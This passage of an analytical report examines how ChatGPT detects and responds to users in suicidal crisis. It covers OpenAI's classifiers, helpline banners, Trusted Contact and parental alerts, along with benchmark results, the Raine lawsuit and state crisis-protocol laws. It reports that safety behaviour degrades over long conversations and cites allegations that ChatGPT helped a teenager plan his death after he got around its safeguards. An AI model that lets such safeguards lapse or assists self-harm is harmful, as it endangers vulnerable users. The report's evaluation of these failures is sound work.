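Unlike Ash, a small app for people who want therapy, ChatGPT is used for everything from homework to tax questions. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million people.

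### From detection to a human contact

Much of ChatGPT's behaviour in a crisis comes from training. Since early 2023, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. It also trains them to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK and to an international directory elsewhere. None of this is a runtime constraint, and a model can fail to do it. OpenAI has therefore added other software around the model:

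| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked reply | A classifier finds that a reply goes against the model's safety training | The software withholds the reply |
| Rerouting | A conversation with another model becomes sensitive | A safer model takes over |
| Crisis message | Software detects content that may relate to distress | The app shows local helplines |
| Safety summary | An earlier conversation contained serious warning signs | ChatGPT receives a short note about them in later conversations |
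| Trusted Contact | Software detects a serious self-harm concern, and human reviewers agree | OpenAI notifies a person the user has chosen |
| Parental alert | A teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress | OpenAI notifies a parent |

ChatGPT's crisis message resembles Ash's banner. OpenAI's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small notice such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". The notice can appear in response to what the user types or, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, to a web page the user is viewing. The company ThroughLine supplies the helplines, and the software selects them by location. OpenAI doesn't give the detection threshold on the help page or say there how often the detection is right.

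Safety summaries are a softer constraint, closer to the protocol that Sword Health inserts into the prompt. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT must then use appropriately. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that the company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

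The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in an unrelated conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't show what happens to the few people whose summaries are wrong.

Trusted Contact comes closest to a full escalation pathway, because it can bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works for adults:

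1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If monitoring software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts from the chat.

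OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which is fast for a company of this size but could be too slow for someone in immediate danger. The workload could also be large. If 1% of the estimated 1.35 million people a week had a trusted contact and each set off one review, the team would have to handle about 80 an hour, day and night. The feature does nothing for users who never set it up, who may include people with nobody to nominate.

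In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat of serious harm to others, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to protect users' privacy.

### Long conversations

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers that block replies also sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

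Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn evaluation, published by OpenAI, that compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The August version gave desirable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

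The same post reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that 91% of the October version's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 630 replies and found 52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated. OpenAI had selected hard cases for these tests, so the 9% of replies that didn't comply with its policy isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

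In May 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had also improved in cases where the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs came from an earlier conversation, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, but the size of the gain limits what they could have been. Suppose b is the share of safe responses before the update. If that share rose by half, the new share is 1.5 × b, which can't exceed 100%:

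b ≤ 100% / 1.5 ≈ 67%

If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, b was at most 50%. On either reading, ChatGPT had given an unsafe or inadequate response in at least a third of these test conversations, months after OpenAI announced reliability of over 95%. The figures are compatible because the tests differ. The evaluation graph from October covered requests for instructions on self-harm, whereas the May tests required the model to connect scattered signs. (If OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, the earlier rate could have been anything.)

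Outside tests also suggest that chatbots still have difficulty with risk that builds gradually. GPT-5.5 was one of the models that rarely responded well in Peart and colleagues' tests with scattered warning signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern from Mpathic, a Seattle company that tested six major models. Fifty clinicians designed its suicide benchmark of 300 role-plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but still had trouble when risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

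### When the crisis banner appeared in ChatGPT Health

Most outside tests send prompts to a model, so they don't capture the crisis message, which is part of the app. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the app itself, using the web version of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. The tests ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after the service launched, when it used GPT-5-mini with thinking enabled.

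The team wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They sent each of the 14 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down the problem, and whether something such as cost made it hard to get care. This produced 224 replies. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) lists how often the "Help is available" banner appeared:

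| Scenario | With test results, of 16 | Without test results, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind | 0 | 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | 0 | 0 |
| First-ever suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | 0 | 0 |
| New suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 | 0 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | 0 | 0 |
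| Passive thoughts of death in worsening depression | 2 | 0 |

The banner appeared at least once in four of the 14 vignettes and every time in only two. Overall, it appeared with 41 of the 224 replies, or 18%.

The top row, which drew the most attention, describes a 27-year-old who reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared every time when the message contained only that account, but never when it also included normal blood results. This is a clear fault, because the blood results have no bearing on the danger. An obvious explanation is that the extra medical text made the detection software less likely to classify the message as a crisis.

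But that explanation doesn't fit the other scenarios. For the patient whose antidepressant had failed, adding test results made the banner more frequent. Across all seven scenarios, the banner appeared with 18 of 112 replies when there were test results and 23 of 112 when there were none. The study doesn't establish what triggers it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the pattern "paradoxically inverted", because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind. The counts support this only weakly, and the evidence that the banner is inconsistent is much stronger. The banner appeared with 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 (24%) when the thoughts were active but there was no method, and 2 of 32 (6%) when the thoughts were passive. The article and its supplement differ on which scenarios included a method, but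 the totals are the same either way. With only seven scenarios, a different result in one could reverse the order.

Replies without the banner could still give reasonable advice. In all 32 replies to the 27-year-old, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians had judged acceptable. But the banner gives the user someone to contact immediately. According to Advisory Board (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health, like ChatGPT, is supposed to refer users to 988 when they express suicidal intent.

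Advisory Board also reports that the app referred people to 988 unnecessarily. The published counts don't show this. They measure only missed banners, because every scenario in the banner test involved suicidal thoughts and called for seeing a doctor within 48 hours.

All the messages followed an exam-style template that asked for a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this format distorts the study's main results on triage, including its finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Those emergencies were one asthma case and one diabetes case, each in two versions. The criticism applies less to the banner, which was separate from the lettered answer. But few people in distress write to a chatbot in this format, and ordinary messages may trigger the banner differently.

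### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

In October 2026, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME on new research showing that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. A benchmark that came out the same month measures exactly this gap. For it, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages, then revised and extended a list of criteria that a language model had drafted for each conversation. They also weighted each criterion by importance, so that:

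score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%, while reference replies that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%. The median model scored high on avoiding harmful content (94.5%) and avoiding moralising (98.2%), but much lower on giving useful resources (70.3%) and calming the situation (46.0%). Most of these models would have scored well on a test that checked only for dangerous content.

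The paper's most striking figure is that models missed at least one required resource step in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. This sounds as if a third of users got no help, but the standard is strict. A reply could give a crisis line and still fail because it left out another step. Of the conversations with a missed step, 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none at any point. In 100 conversations where the model recognised the crisis, that works out as follows:

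missed at least one resource step ≈ 35

no route to human help in the final reply = 35.3 × 0.18 ≈ 6

no route to human help anywhere = 35.3 × 0.055 ≈ 2

Few replies therefore failed to mention human help at all, although two in 100 would still be a very large number of people for a chatbot of ChatGPT's size. The benchmark also tests models with a standard system prompt, so its scores don't reflect whether an app displays a helpline next to an incomplete reply.

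Three language models graded the replies. They agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.73 against 0.64), and a panel of different judges produced almost the same ranking. However, the scores depend partly on length, since a longer reply has more room to meet every criterion. The low median score for safety disclaimers (8.3%) may not be a serious fault, since HopeBot's users grew tired of reading that it wasn't a psychologist. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, also has a conflict of interest, because Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025 and Meta's Muse Spark models took the top two places.

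Another benchmark, VERA-MH, measures some of the same things with simulated users. It rates a chatbot on whether it detects risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and is clear about the limits of AI. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined whether the ratings are reliable. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbot. Three clinicians and a language model rated each conversation using the same scoring form.

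The six VERA-MH clinicians agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77), and the LLM judge agreed well with their consensus (0.81). The clinicians in Sword Health's study reached only 0.43 on proper escalation. Much of the difference may be because the VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which also employs the VERA-MH study's authors, and trained together on a detailed 30-item form. High agreement shows that people can apply the form consistently, but it doesn't show that following the form protects anyone.

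On the form, a chatbot that flags a risk that isn't there is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm", while one that misses a real risk is rated "high potential for harm". Most clinicians would probably agree with that order, but it means a chatbot can raise false alarms often without ever getting the worst rating for them. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed marks for realism. The study's main results are about how reliable the test is, so they don't establish how safe ChatGPT is.

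Apps made for mental health don't necessarily handle crisis messages better than general-purpose chatbots. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages based on the Columbia scale, each indicating higher risk than the last. None responded adequately by the study's original standard. Under a looser one, 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate. The chatbots commonly failed to provide emergency contact information.

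Even when ChatGPT refers a user to a crisis line, the referral may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about thoughts that she hid from her parents, best friend and therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI added 15 months after the woman's death, connects users to a friend or relative, who usually has no such training.

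### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. Testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute then explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They received no alerts from these accounts (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

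*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two in 450 isn't the share of crises the system caught, because one conversation can contain many prompts and some of them may not have called for an alert. The new accounts triggered no alerts at all, which is more worrying. A single fault in how new accounts link to parents could explain this, but a linking fault would leave the parents of a teenager in danger as uninformed as a detection fault would.

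The institute's director, Tom Siegel, recommended that teenagers not use the product, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). In the organisation's earlier tests, staff at two school services did reach guardians quickly, but OpenAI has to do this for far more users.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Morrin and colleagues, Raine had talked with ChatGPT for months and sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The model was reportedly GPT-4o.

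His parents allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content and that the company didn't intervene (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). They also allege that he told ChatGPT about four earlier attempts and that it then helped him plan his death (Engadget, *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm*).

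OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied responsibility for the death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides' figures could be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times while a classifier flagged 377 messages and no person looked at any of them. If so, detection wasn't the main failure, because a classifier that can misjudge one message is still unlikely to misjudge hundreds from the same person. The question would then be what OpenAI should have done after the flags, and when. An audit like the one of Ash, which counted a conversation as a success if the user got crisis contacts, might well have passed many of these conversations.

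To prove that OpenAI caused the death, the parents would also have to show that ChatGPT's replies, or the lack of intervention, affected what their son did. OpenAI's later additions, such as parental alerts and Trusted Contact, show that more intervention was technically possible, but not that it would have saved him.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The court had yet to assign a coordinating judge, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. Combining the cases did not determine whether the allegations were true, and those in Raine had not yet gone to trial. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings in such cases often leave out facts.

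### Laws that require a crisis protocol

Until 2025, developers could mostly decide whether their chatbots had a crisis protocol. That year California and New York passed laws that require one for certain chatbots, while Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy. The table describes the three laws as enacted.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 |
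| Applies to | Companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations | AI companions, which simulate a continuing human relationship | Anyone who offers therapy, including through AI |
| Must respond to | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same, with "reasonable efforts" to detect them | No requirement |
| Must show the user | A referral to a crisis service | A referral to a crisis service | No requirement |
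| Must publish | Details of the protocol | No requirement | No requirement |
| Must report | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and the protocols, from July 2027 | No requirement | No requirement |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people the violation has injured | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | State fines of up to $10,000 a violation |

Whether ChatGPT falls under the first two laws depends on their definitions. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT has many other uses and can remember earlier conversations, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. New York defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or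 technical help. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that ChatGPT isn't an AI companion under New York's law.

Inflection AI wrote its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) for the chatbot Pi to comply with the California law's publication rule. When the software detects content about suicide or self-harm, Pi is supposed to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage the user to seek support and give local crisis resources from ThroughLine, which also supplies OpenAI. Clinicians can criticise the published steps but can't tell from them how often the detection works.

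Neither law requires a company to show that its protocol works. California's comes closer, because it also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the number companies must report is how many referrals they issue. If that rule were applied to the ChatGPT Health study, the state would receive a count of 41 referrals and no information about the 183 replies without a banner. A company that lowered its detection threshold would report more referrals, even if all the additional ones went to people in no danger.

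A more useful report would include sensitivity and specificity on a shared set of test conversations, along with how soon the referral appeared. Regulators would have to test the finished app, with its banners and alerts, and keep some conversations secret so developers couldn't train on them. Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, and the same caution would apply to any single benchmark.

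Illinois law instead reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The law limits what companies can offer as therapy, and Slingshot blocked Ash in the state. Because the law doesn't limit what people can discuss with a chatbot, residents can still tell ChatGPT that they are suicidal, but it doesn't require ChatGPT to show them a crisis line.
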